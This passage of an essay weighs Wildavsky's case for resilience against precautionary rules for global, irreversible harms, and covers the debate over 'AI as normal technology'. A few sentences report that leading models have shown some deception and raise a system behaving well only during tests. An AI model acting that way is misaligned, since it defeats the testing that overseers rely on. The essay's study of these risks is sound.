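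In the book's chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky describes anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers, for example by banning the sale of a drug. Resilience deals with dangers that have already appeared, and his example is a biomedical industry that can create new drugs for new diseases. Resilience takes practice, because an organisation that has never met adversity can hardly become good at coping with it.

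Wildavsky thought resilience was the worse strategy only where people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and act on that knowledge. He considered such knowledge rare. In the interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, he told the broadcaster Michael Phillips that he had looked for correct predictions of the important developments of his lifetime, such as the computer revolution, feminism and nuclear warfare, and had found none. That claim is too strong, since physicists warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a nuclear bomb might be possible. AIDS is a better example, because Wildavsky knew of nobody who had foreseen it. Nobody could therefore have prepared a remedy, but a biotechnology industry that had grown up for other reasons could start work on one.

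False alarms also cost money. If an agency spends equally on a hundred predicted dangers and only one would have occurred, 99% of its money has bought nothing, and the country has less left to deal with dangers that nobody foresaw.

Some global dangers pass Wildavsky's test. Astronomers who find a large asteroid early enough can calculate when it will arrive and roughly how much damage it would do, so a space agency knows what it has to prevent. The biologists who worry about the fertiliser microbe, by contrast, know what might happen but not how likely it is or how quickly it would unfold.

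### Safety and danger in the same objects

Wildavsky also denied that planners can simply pick the safer option. The American Enterprise Institute's post *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) quotes his claim that safety and harm are "intertwined in the same acts and objects". A regulator who removes a danger may therefore also remove a protection. Wildavsky often pointed out that a potato's skin contains both its poison and its vitamins. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but people who drank untreated water would catch worse diseases.

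Contemporary Thinkers, a reference site on political writers, gives Wildavsky's example of a ban on a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. Manufacturers may replace the chemical with one that scientists understand much less well. Safety equipment can cause similar trouble. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Wildavsky and Nichols warn that a nuclear plant's safety systems may interfere with one another, a concern Perrow shared.

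If nobody can list the dangers in advance, the best protection is whatever helps against most of them. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, recommend building up wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and capable organisations, because people can use these to deal with problems nobody foresaw. They cite the lawyer Peter Huber's estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

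Wildavsky's belief that wealth protects health suggests a test for safety rules. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, says bluntly that they must save more people than they kill. Suppose, for illustration, that a country loses one life for every 20 million dollars of income it gives up. A rule that costs a billion dollars would then kill 50 people, so it must save more than 50 to pass.

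The evidence that wealth brings safety is real but mixed. Sick people earn less, so part of the link between income and health runs from health to income. The typhoid death rates that Wildavsky and Wildavsky print also support anticipation. Typhoid killed about 27 of every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the twentieth century and almost none by the late 1940s, largely because public authorities had identified the danger and begun to filter and chlorinate city water. Wildavsky himself told Phillips that public-health measures are a proper use of prevention. A richer country could also pay for the waterworks more easily, so the long rise in health is evidence for wealth and anticipation together. It doesn't show whether the next dollar should go toward increasing wealth or anticipating dangers.

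### Simon, Homer-Dixon and the supply of ingenuity

The economist Julian Simon made a more confident claim in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He argued that people respond to shortages in ways that eventually leave them better off than if the shortages had never happened. When copper runs short, its price rises, so miners look for new deposits, manufacturers use less and inventors look for substitutes. Simon thought a growing population brought more problems in the short run but also more people to solve them, and he regarded human minds as the ultimate resource.

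In 1980 Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would not rise over the next ten years. World population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, yet all five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576. The bet is weak evidence for the theory, because metal prices also swing with recessions and wars, and Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

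Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, answered optimists of this kind in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000). He agreed that people respond to scarcity with ideas, but argued that the need for ideas can grow faster than the supply as societies become more complex and their problems arrive faster. The ideas they need include what he called social ingenuity, meaning ideas for building and reforming institutions such as markets, courts and research agencies. Without such institutions, a country may never produce a drought-resistant crop, or may produce one that farmers cannot get. Scarcity can also reduce the supply of ingenuity, because groups fight over what is left and the strongest block reforms that would hurt their interests. In his view, then, adaptation depends partly on the institutions whose weakness is in dispute.

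Simon's process also depends on an early and gradual warning. When copper becomes scarce, thousands of people see its price rise long before it runs out. There would be no such warning before the microbe escaped. The price of wheat would rise only after soils had begun to fail, and farmers would then need a cure within a few harvests.

### Many dispersed corrections

Someone who presumes resilience can accept most of what Perrow and Sagan found about large organisations. Wildavsky wrote in his 1979 letter that such organisations promote uniform responses, which are as likely to be wrong as late. He thought centralised anticipation would make the expected harms rarer but the unexpected ones more disastrous, because everyone would depend on one response and prevention would already have used up the reserves. His remedy was variety, so he wanted the country to get its energy from many sources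 and said he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

On this view, a planner who distrusts her agency should rely more on people and organisations that can each notice and correct a small part of the problem, such as farmers who use different fertilisers, soil scientists in several countries, and seed banks that no single ministry controls. Just replacing the agency with a stricter one would be a mistake. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, describes a free society as one that lets very many people make small forays into the unknown, some of which end badly, and everyone else learns from them.

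In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) starts from Perrow's argument and reaches a conclusion close to Wildavsky's. He expects AI systems that act quickly inside complicated networks to cause accidents that nobody can wholly prevent. He concludes that companies and countries that get better at withstanding such accidents will gain an advantage. He makes this case for incidents well below the level of a national or global catastrophe.

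That limit matters because dispersed trials protect people only while errors stay where they happen. According to Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If ten companies try ten fertilisers and one of them poisons a valley, the other companies learn from it. But when a microbe can spread everywhere, each factory is a trial on the whole world, so more factories mean more danger, and people learn from an escape only after the damage is done. Suppose each factory independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting the microbe escape. Over ten years, a single factory has about a 1% chance of causing an escape. With a hundred factories, the chance that at least one does so is 63%.

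### The case for resilience to artificial intelligence

The most detailed current version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly but over decades, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies. They ask governments to centre their strategy on resilience, which they define as acting now to deal better with unexpected developments later. Their definition is broader than Wildavsky's because it includes preparing before any harm occurs.

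Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. Governments might do this by controlling exports, licensing developers or banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such rules to fail because the knowledge is already widespread, models of a given ability keep getting cheaper to build, and criminals ignore licences. Governments would have to impose ever harsher restrictions to get the same effect.

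They also think that nonproliferation makes societies brittle. If thousands of applications depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them to a common-cause failure, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. A single leaked model could also defeat the whole policy after officials had spent years neglecting other defences.

They would put the main defences where attacks arrive. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot know whether the user is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so making it refuse would block honest users and barely slow down thieves. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against fraudulent messages whoever or whatever wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the wider measures they favour into four groups:

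- protection for the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- the means of making good policy, including research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers and technical experts in government;
- measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers;
- measures that help if AI is a normal technology, such as open model releases and competition among companies and regulators.

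They admit that the measures in the last group could make it harder to control a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. So even on their account, protecting against ordinary harms can increase the danger of an irreversible one.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asking whether AI really is normal. He largely accepted their economic forecast, but thought that AI's unpredicted abilities, especially in hacking and biology, could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people to prevent harms that have not yet happened, burdens those who did not directly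 cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers. They do not reject all such interventions, but they want a stronger justification for each of these features.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military force, although the enriched uranium needed for a bomb is hard to get. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that the models anyone can use are only a few months behind the most capable ones. If restrictions delay access by only months, governments should use that time to strengthen defences, and testing models before release could help them do so.

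Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that no human could match, and attackers could download them as freely as defenders. Defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems and could repair the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that things went badly for a time in the internet's early years, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses use AI to search for their own weaknesses, and to pay experts outside the technology companies who report flaws.

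They propose defending against biological attacks by improving the screening of orders to synthetic biology companies, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report the gaps they find. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

They blame the neglect of these measures on the way governments work. A legislature has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and many local bodies have to act on the warnings they receive. They think accumulated vetoes and procedures have left the United States bad at coordinating such work. An order against AI companies is easier because the executive can issue it alone, and more satisfying because it burdens the firms that create the risk. In slides on the original thesis, Narayanan described preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track", but the 2026 essay calls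 the government's record on resilience underwhelming.

Resilience therefore needs competent institutions too, and a planner who presumes that agencies fail must presume the same of those that repair power grids. The advantage of resilience is that partial success often helps. If one hospital secures its computers, its patients are safer even when the next hospital does nothing. Not every measure on the list has this advantage. An attacker who wants dangerous DNA needs only one supplier that doesn't screen its orders, so screening, like licensing, can fail at a single weak point.

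### Rebuttals and replies

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, rebut the pair's 2025 essay at length. They disagree most about self-improvement. The forecasters expect that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself repeatedly, until it is far more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor allow for. They also object to the essay's treatment of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its makers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compared it with an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and contrasted it with the risk of nuclear war, which more observation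 would do little to settle.

AI Futures Project reply that this distinction does not hold, because new facts could change estimates of nuclear war too, and skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one have differed tenfold. Even if the distinction held, it would be a bad reason to set a danger aside, because being very unsure about a danger is different from knowing that it is absent. In early March 2020, some people thought a coronavirus pandemic too speculative to worry about, since it depended on the unproven assumption that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. As AI Futures Project acknowledge, Narayanan and Kapoor never told officials to ignore speculative risks, but they did give those risks lower priority.

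The AI Futures Project also doubts that wider access to a technology helps governments respond to a shock. A state could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily if there were a few large banks than if there were thousands of cryptocurrencies. And if the defenders' AI systems are themselves misaligned, having more of them would not protect people. It wants to prepare for a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

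A later critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), adds that AI could cause a catastrophe without going rogue, just by lowering the skill needed to make a lethal pathogen. But the two sides disagree much more about the danger than about most of the measures. The critique accepts that the policy conclusions about resilience and decentralisation can survive its objections. AI Futures Project also supports transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and regards Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

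The 2026 essay replies to Thompson, but it also partly answers the point about pathogens. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker still has to obtain materials, equipment and practical skill, and that defenders can obstruct each of these steps. This argument covers only misuse by people. Their answer on misaligned systems is still their 2025 argument that organisations will test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misreads its instructions will fail early.

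The AI Futures Project doubts that companies will be so careful. It cites an untested update after which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and the company briefly took it offline. The 2025 answer also relies on trial and error, which works only if a system that would fail in an important role also fails in a minor one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem that developers can solve, but if a system behaved well only during tests, the early failures their argument depends on would not occur.

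### The exception for errors without recovery

Wildavsky had already considered a disaster that allows no second attempt. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society whose institutions were so discredited, or whose surroundings were so precarious, that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. People there, they wrote, would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In a 1979 letter, Wildavsky similarly favored guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils, because he thought that relying on resilience alone would overload people's capacity to respond.

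Given this concession, anyone who follows Wildavsky should agree with Bostrom that trial and error cannot be the way to handle a disaster that allows no recovery. If an escaped microbe would permanently ruin the world's soils, people's ability to recover from floods and epidemics is not a sufficient reason to license the factory.

However, Wildavsky and Weiner immediately added the worry that people can recognise only so many evils that have actually appeared, while the disasters that might occur are potentially limitless. A government will exhaust itself if it guards against them all, but may miss the one that destroys it if it ignores them. People can imagine almost any new technology leading to ruin, and the concession includes no rule for deciding which scenarios to spend money on.

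Wildavsky's own judgement of a similar case shows how much this leaves undecided, because the fertiliser company could use every argument he made. Discussing the release of genetically engineered organisms with Phillips, he said that even the strongest critics thought an accident unlikely, though they feared it could be bad. He added that nobody had yet caught even a cold from the work, and he expected large benefits, including treatments for genetic disease and crops that tolerate frost. He thought it foolish to refuse these benefits because of a remote danger.

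But a clean record with organisms that die out in the wild is poor evidence about one that might survive there. Wildavsky also gave far more weight to the low probability of an accident than to the size of the loss, whereas the test in the 1978 passage is whether an error would spread beyond recovery, which is what the biologists fear. Someone could accept Wildavsky's principle and still reject his verdict on the microbe.

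Anticipation does not become easier when people need it more. The planner still has to know what to prevent and how, and she has no earlier permanent disaster to study. She can reduce this difficulty with measures that require little foresight. If the company must use a microbe that cannot live outside the factory, an escape will probably stay small, whatever caused it, and people can keep learning from mistakes. Wildavsky's followers and critics could both support that rule, but they would still disagree about a technology that nobody can try on a small scale.

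The 1978 passage also links the need for anticipation to distrust. Wildavsky wrote a year later that the less people trust future generations to choose wisely, the more evils they must prevent now. By this reasoning, a planner who presumes that institutions fail has more reason to anticipate disasters, but she will usually need an institution to do so.

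## The case for precaution when the harm is global and cannot be undone

Wildavsky agreed that people must anticipate the disasters from which they could not recover, but he did not say how much they should give up to avoid one. Defenders of precaution have tried to answer that question. Some argue that small chances of ruin add up, some that waiting is valuable because people can learn more in the meantime, and some that a choice should be judged by its worst possible outcome. All three arguments would make the planner slow to license the fertiliser microbe, but they depend on different premises, so she can reject one and keep another.

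### How small chances of ruin add up

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the most uncompromising argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events, and his four co-authors include a philosopher and a mathematician. They accept cost-benefit analysis for most decisions. If a factory poisons a river, for example, the loss is limited, and past accidents give some idea of how often such things happen. They want a different rule for actions that could cause irreversible harm throughout a whole system. They argue that nobody should take such an action without near-certainty that it is safe, and that the people proposing it must prove it.

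The model for this argument is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the table. Mathematicians call such a state an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stops there. Averages can mislead badly when there is such a barrier. Suppose a bet doubles the gambler's money nine times in ten and otherwise takes everything. Each bet makes an average profit of 80%, yet a gambler who stakes his whole fortune twenty times in a row has only a 12% chance of having any money left.

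Taleb and colleagues use a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin as an example of a risk that looks reasonable. If exposures to it are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.9999^*n*, so the chance of ruin is about 9.5% after 1,000 exposures and 63% after 10,000. Any company can describe its own project as a one-off, so the reasoning that permits one such risk permits all the others. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

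That conclusion does not follow from the arithmetic alone. Suppose the risk of ruin is 1% this century and halves every century after that. The sum 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on never exceeds 2%, so the chance that ruin never comes is about 98%. Independent risks make ruin certain only if their sum grows without limit. The planner's licence adds only one exposure, so the argument also needs the premise that people will keep taking such risks and that the risks will not shrink fast enough. This may well be true of new technologies, but it is a forecast about later generations.

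A defender can reply that the planner is setting a policy, because other companies will cite her decision. If so, she needs to limit the total risk. If she allowed a total of 1% for all time, she could approve about a hundred projects that each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, and then no more. Taleb and colleagues would refuse even that allowance. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so they count permanent destruction as infinite harm, and in their view any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. Critics of precaution have emphasized the problems with treating harm as infinite.

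### Fat tails, doubt and the burden of proof

Taleb and colleagues think the planner cannot learn from experience how large the danger is, because of the way losses are distributed when things are closely connected. Human weight has what statisticians call thin tails. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one more person hardly changes the total weight of a crowd. Wealth has fat tails, and a single billionaire may own more than everyone else in the crowd combined.

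Fat-tailed distributions can be formally defined as the "subexponential" ones. For these, as *x* grows, the probability that two independent losses add up to more than *x* approaches twice the probability that a single loss exceeds *x*. So when the total is enormous, one of the two losses was almost certainly enormous on its own. Two people who together weigh 300 kilograms, by contrast, are probably both heavy. A long run of small losses is therefore poor evidence about the next big one when the tails are fat. Before the 2008 financial crash, decades of calm had led economists to speak of a "great moderation", while banks were growing so dependent on one another that one failure could spread to them all.

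Taleb and colleagues believe that nature has mostly thin tails at the scale of the planet, because oceans and mountains stop local disasters from spreading. Trade and travel have removed many of these barriers, as invasive species and pandemics show. They add that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone able to observe it must live on a planet where life survived.

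They also argue that doubt about the science should make people more careful. If forecasts of a harm are unreliable, the harm may be milder than forecast or much worse, and a wider spread of possible outcomes usually puts more of them beyond the point of no return. Rupert Read, the philosopher among them, applies this to global warming in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. He says that people who distrust climate models should want stronger action than people who trust them, since a bad model can err in either direction.

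This is right about doubt over the size of an effect, but doubt over its probability can lower the chance of ruin. Suppose the planner thinks a technology is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a risk of 2 in 10,000 per exposure. The average risk is 1 in 10,000, but the chance of ruin over 10,000 exposures is 43%, compared with 63% if the risk were known to be 1 in 10,000. It is lower because there is a 50% chance that the technology is safe however many times people are exposed to it.

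The burden of proof is heavy under this rule, because a clean record does little to meet it. Taleb and colleagues compare someone who cites past trials to a player who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the last shot killed no one. So the fertiliser company would have to argue from theory. Taleb and colleagues think scientists can often establish whether a harm can spread worldwide by studying what is connected to what, without computing any probability. The company could meet that test by showing that its microbe needs a chemical found only in the factory, which would count for much more than a thousand uneventful days of production.

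### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues applied their rule to nuclear power and to genetically modified (GM) crops, and reached opposite conclusions. A reactor accident can do terrible damage, but its reach is limited and scientists have studied radiation for a long time, so a government may use ordinary risk analysis to assess a small number of reactors. They argued that GM crops can breed with wild plants, and that nobody can then separate the two. People also eat GM crops nearly everywhere. In 2014, almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified.

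"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" calls for severe limits on GM crops. It rejects the defense that farmers have always modified crops. A harmful variety produced by traditional breeding tends to die out locally before it spreads far, while an engineered variety can cover huge areas before anyone has seen how it behaves over many seasons. The paper also refuses to count the relief of hunger as a reason against the limits, comparing that argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

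Many critics objected that the argument assumed what it had to prove. An article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (2016), on a website sympathetic to biotechnology, complained that Taleb and colleagues assumed that growing GM crops could lead to total ruin and then "trivially predict a GMO apocalypse". According to Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*, Ropeik, a risk consultant, looked through the studies they cited and found that most were suspect work by known opponents of the crops and that none pointed to ruin even if sound. The Parrott Lab, a plant laboratory at the University of Georgia, took the paper to describe one GM variety replacing the world's other crops and a new disease then wiping it out, and said that this ignored biological constraints.

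Another critic, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015), denied that GM organisms form a meaningful class. The objection is serious because whether a plant can spread out of control depends on the plant and the new trait. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, on their project page *The Precautionary Principle*, narrow the claim to transgenics (organisms that have received transferred genes) and call these a distinct class of risk. But that class still includes both maize, which can barely reproduce without a farmer, and organisms that thrive in the wild.

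When a biologist raised such questions, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) answered in *Response to review by Trevor Charles* that their analysis was not a statistical one based on biological experiments. The original paper makes the same point with an analogy to roulette, where nobody asks an expert on the odds whether he is a carpenter, although a carpenter built the wheel. In a 2015 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman, who is generally sympathetic to Taleb, singled out the carpenter remark for praise.

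The roulette analogy is a good answer to someone who thinks that knowing genetics is enough to judge a long series of small risks. It doesn't answer the main criticism, though, because an expert on odds can calculate the chance of ruin only after biologists have found that ruin is possible. In the fertiliser case, several biologists have given reasons to think that the microbe could survive outside the factory and spread permanently. The planner could therefore accept the ruin argument for the microbe and reject it for maize.

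### What it is worth to wait

Even if no loss is infinite, there may be good reason to hold back from an irreversible choice. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a forest of virgin redwoods that the authorities could keep for visitors or open to loggers. The authorities could keep the forest now and still log it later, but they could not undo the logging. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts their conclusion that the expected benefits of logging should be reduced to account for the options it destroys. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages, and ignore what they might learn later, will choose the irreversible course too often.

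Suppose, for example, that a project yields a benefit of 1 if it is safe, but has a 2% chance of being unsafe and causing a loss of 20. If a planner starts now, her expected gain is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.58, which makes it a good project by ordinary standards. If she waits, the delay reduces the benefit to 0.9, but she learns from a study whether the project is safe and cancels it if it is not. Her expected gain is then 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88. Waiting reduces her gain by 0.1 in the likely case that the project is safe, but avoids an expected loss of 0.4.

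Now suppose people could repair the damage, with a total loss of 0.5. Starting now would be worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.97.

| Choice | Permanent harm, loss of 20 | Repairable harm, cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Wait, then start only if safe | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The probability of danger is the same in both columns, but the planner should wait when the harm is large and permanent and start when she can repair it with little loss. This holds even if she is risk-neutral and the possible loss is finite. If the chance of danger were below about 1 in 200, however, she should start at once even when the harm is permanent, because the certain loss from delay would outweigh the protection it gives.

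Fisher later listed the conditions under which the reversible choice has this extra value. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, time must be likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the options must be irreversible. For the microbe, the second condition matters most. If the study revealed nothing and the planner went ahead anyway, the delay would lower the project's value from 0.58 to 0.48. She therefore has to ask whether a sealed greenhouse can show how the microbe behaves in open soil, or whether only a release would. The calculation also assumes that whoever commissions the study will act on the result.

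In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) turned the economists' point into a rule for governments, which he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know too little about its size and likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. An investor buys a similar option when she buys land containing gold that is still too expensive to mine. She may never dig, but she has paid for the chance to do so if the cost falls. A regulator may give up something other than money, for example by leaving a forest standing or limiting a factory to a small pilot plant.

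American law already has rules for decisions that cannot be undone. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" before they proceed with a project. Preparing this description takes time and money, but officials learn what they would be giving up while they can still reject the project.

Sunstein warns that "irreversible" is ambiguous. Time runs one way, so in a sense even a wasted afternoon is irreversible. Some permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, are too minor to need a special principle. Environmentalists usually mean that a change is both lasting and serious. Some also mean that the lost thing was unlike anything that could replace it, as when a species dies out. Sunstein thinks this last meaning reflects a real concern but doesn't determine how much a regulator should spend.

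Economists call a cost irreversible when the money cannot be recovered, and in this sense both acting and waiting may be irreversible. The judge Richard Posner argued that cutting greenhouse gas emissions now gives us the option of slowing global warming more cheaply later, since the gases stay in the air for a very long time. But a power company cannot recover what it spends on replacing its plants, so uncertainty could equally be a reason to delay. Fisher thought that theory alone could not settle whether irreversibility favors acting or waiting on climate change. Sunstein sides with Posner because he judges the permanent losses from warming to be larger than the permanent costs of preventing it.

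The fertiliser decision also risks permanent losses on both sides. If the planner waits five years and the microbe turns out to be safe, some children will have gone hungry in the meantime, and some of them will have died. The economist can count those deaths as part of the harm from delay. If they are few compared with the harm an escape would do, waiting is still the better choice, but we know that from comparing the two losses, which irreversibility alone could not tell us.

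### Choosing by the worst outcome

Option value required a probability for the danger, and the biologists in the fertiliser case cannot assign one. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. One rule that works without probabilities is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Opening the factory could, at worst, permanently ruin the soils that feed the world. The worst outcome of keeping it closed is that farmers go on paying for expensive fertiliser, so under maximin it stays closed.

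As a rule for everyday life, maximin is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a man in New York who must choose between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago, to which he would have to fly. The worst outcome of taking the better job is death in a plane crash, so maximin keeps him in New York. The philosopher John Rawls knew of this weakness when he used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to choose principles for a just society, and he listed special conditions under which the rule makes sense. Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, took these conditions over to environmental threats. They are:

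- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or have reason to discount the ones they have;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

Stephen Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by inventing a catastrophe. The case of the man in New York does not meet the test because airlines publish accident rates and he cares a great deal about the better job.

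The microbe case meets some of Gardiner's conditions more easily than others. Nobody has probabilities, several biologists consider the danger realistic, and the ruin of the world's soils is plainly unacceptable. It is doubtful, though, that people would care little about the gains they would give up. A rich country with plenty of fertiliser might care little about a cheaper kind. A country where poor harvests kill thousands of people cares very much, and may also find the minimum that maximin guarantees unacceptable. Gardiner's principle could not decide the case then, because both options would have outcomes that people could not accept. It settles the case only if there is some tolerable way to feed people without the microbe, so the search for alternatives is part of the argument for precaution.

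Philosophers disagree about how much of precaution Gardiner's account covers. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) proposes looking instead at the precautionary practices used in navigation, and denies that they can be ranked from weak to strong. A captain who slows down in fog and one who posts a second lookout are both being careful, and neither is applying a version of maximin. This is a fair objection to the claim that one principle underlies all caution, but it matters less to the planner, who only needs to know whether Gardiner's conditions hold in her case.

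Philosophers also disagree about how much it matters that the probabilities are unknown. Rawls later wrote that this condition was less important than the other two. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) supports this view by arguing that a person's attitude to risk is a better basis for worst-case reasoning than a dislike of unknown odds. Someone may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcome even when she knows exactly how likely it is. Read holds a similar view on moral grounds, because he thinks it wrong to gamble with some harms to other people, even at known odds. If they are right, the planner would still have a case for caution after biologists had estimated the probability of harm.

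Critics have long said that a rule about worst cases would forbid everything, since almost any act might end in disaster. By this rule, they argue, someone who feared being run over would never leave home. Read's reply is that staying at home forever is also dangerous, because lack of exercise makes people ill, so a careful person has to consider precaution "in the round". This is sensible, but it brings back the need to weigh one danger against another. Read accepts that the weighing is partly numerical, but insists that most of it takes judgement.

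The requirement that threats be realistic also matters for the law. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and obliges states to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about how probable this is, and rely on a general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". That threshold is too low, because hardly any risk is known to be zero. Gardiner's version of precaution would require them to show how AI could realistically cause extinction, and they devote an earlier part of their article to this.

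Sunstein's second rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, is easier to combine with ordinary policy. It advises extra precautions against worst cases that may be catastrophic. Sunstein (2006) gives three reasons for it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

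Only the last of these departs from weighing costs and benefits. A danger with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80,000, so a government that treats the risk as zero is mistaken even by the standards of cost-benefit analysis. The point about politicians likewise corrects a bias in the people who weigh the costs and benefits. An economist committed to cost-benefit analysis could accept both points and still reject maximin. Sunstein limits the principle to cases where removing the worst outcome does not cause more serious problems than it solves.

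### Maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe

Bostrom responded to the same worry with a different rule, maxipok, under which people should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He set it out in his 2002 paper and defended it in 2013 against maximin, which he thought useless here because some risk of extinction will remain whatever people do, so every option has the same worst outcome. At most, he wrote, maximin would imply that people should party as if there were no tomorrow.

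Suppose humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction from other causes this century, and the fertiliser factory would raise it to 1.2%. Extinction is then the worst possible outcome whether or not the planner grants the licence, so maximin no longer favours refusal. Maxipok still does, because refusal keeps the chance of extinction lower. A supporter of Gardiner could reply that the planner should compare only the outcomes that depend on her choice. Maximin would then favour refusal again, but this reply fails when every option adds some danger of its own.

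Bostrom's rule, maxipok, can also recommend taking a risk of ruin. If taxes on the factory would pay for a defence against pandemics that cut the other dangers from 1% to 0.5%, the total risk would be about 0.7% with the factory and 1% without it, so maxipok would favour the licence. Taleb and colleagues would still refuse it. They accept barriers that keep harm from spreading, and they prefer to remove a dangerous activity, but they oppose adding a new intervention against an existing threat, because its side effects may create another danger of the same kind. Which rule is wiser depends on how far the planner can trust estimates such as 0.5%. Maxipok helps little when she has no probabilities, the situation Gardiner designed his conditions for.

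The case for maxipok depends on the value of the future. If humanity might last for millions of years, having a good century rather than a poor one matters little compared with having a future at all. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born will find this less persuasive. The rule also leaves out much that other defenders of precaution care about, since a war that killed 99% of humanity would count as okay if the survivors eventually recovered. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb and grants that preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral aim. A planner who followed no other rule would guard against the microbe only to the extent that she believed hungry survivors could not rebuild.

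## The case for weighing costs and benefits even when extinction is possible

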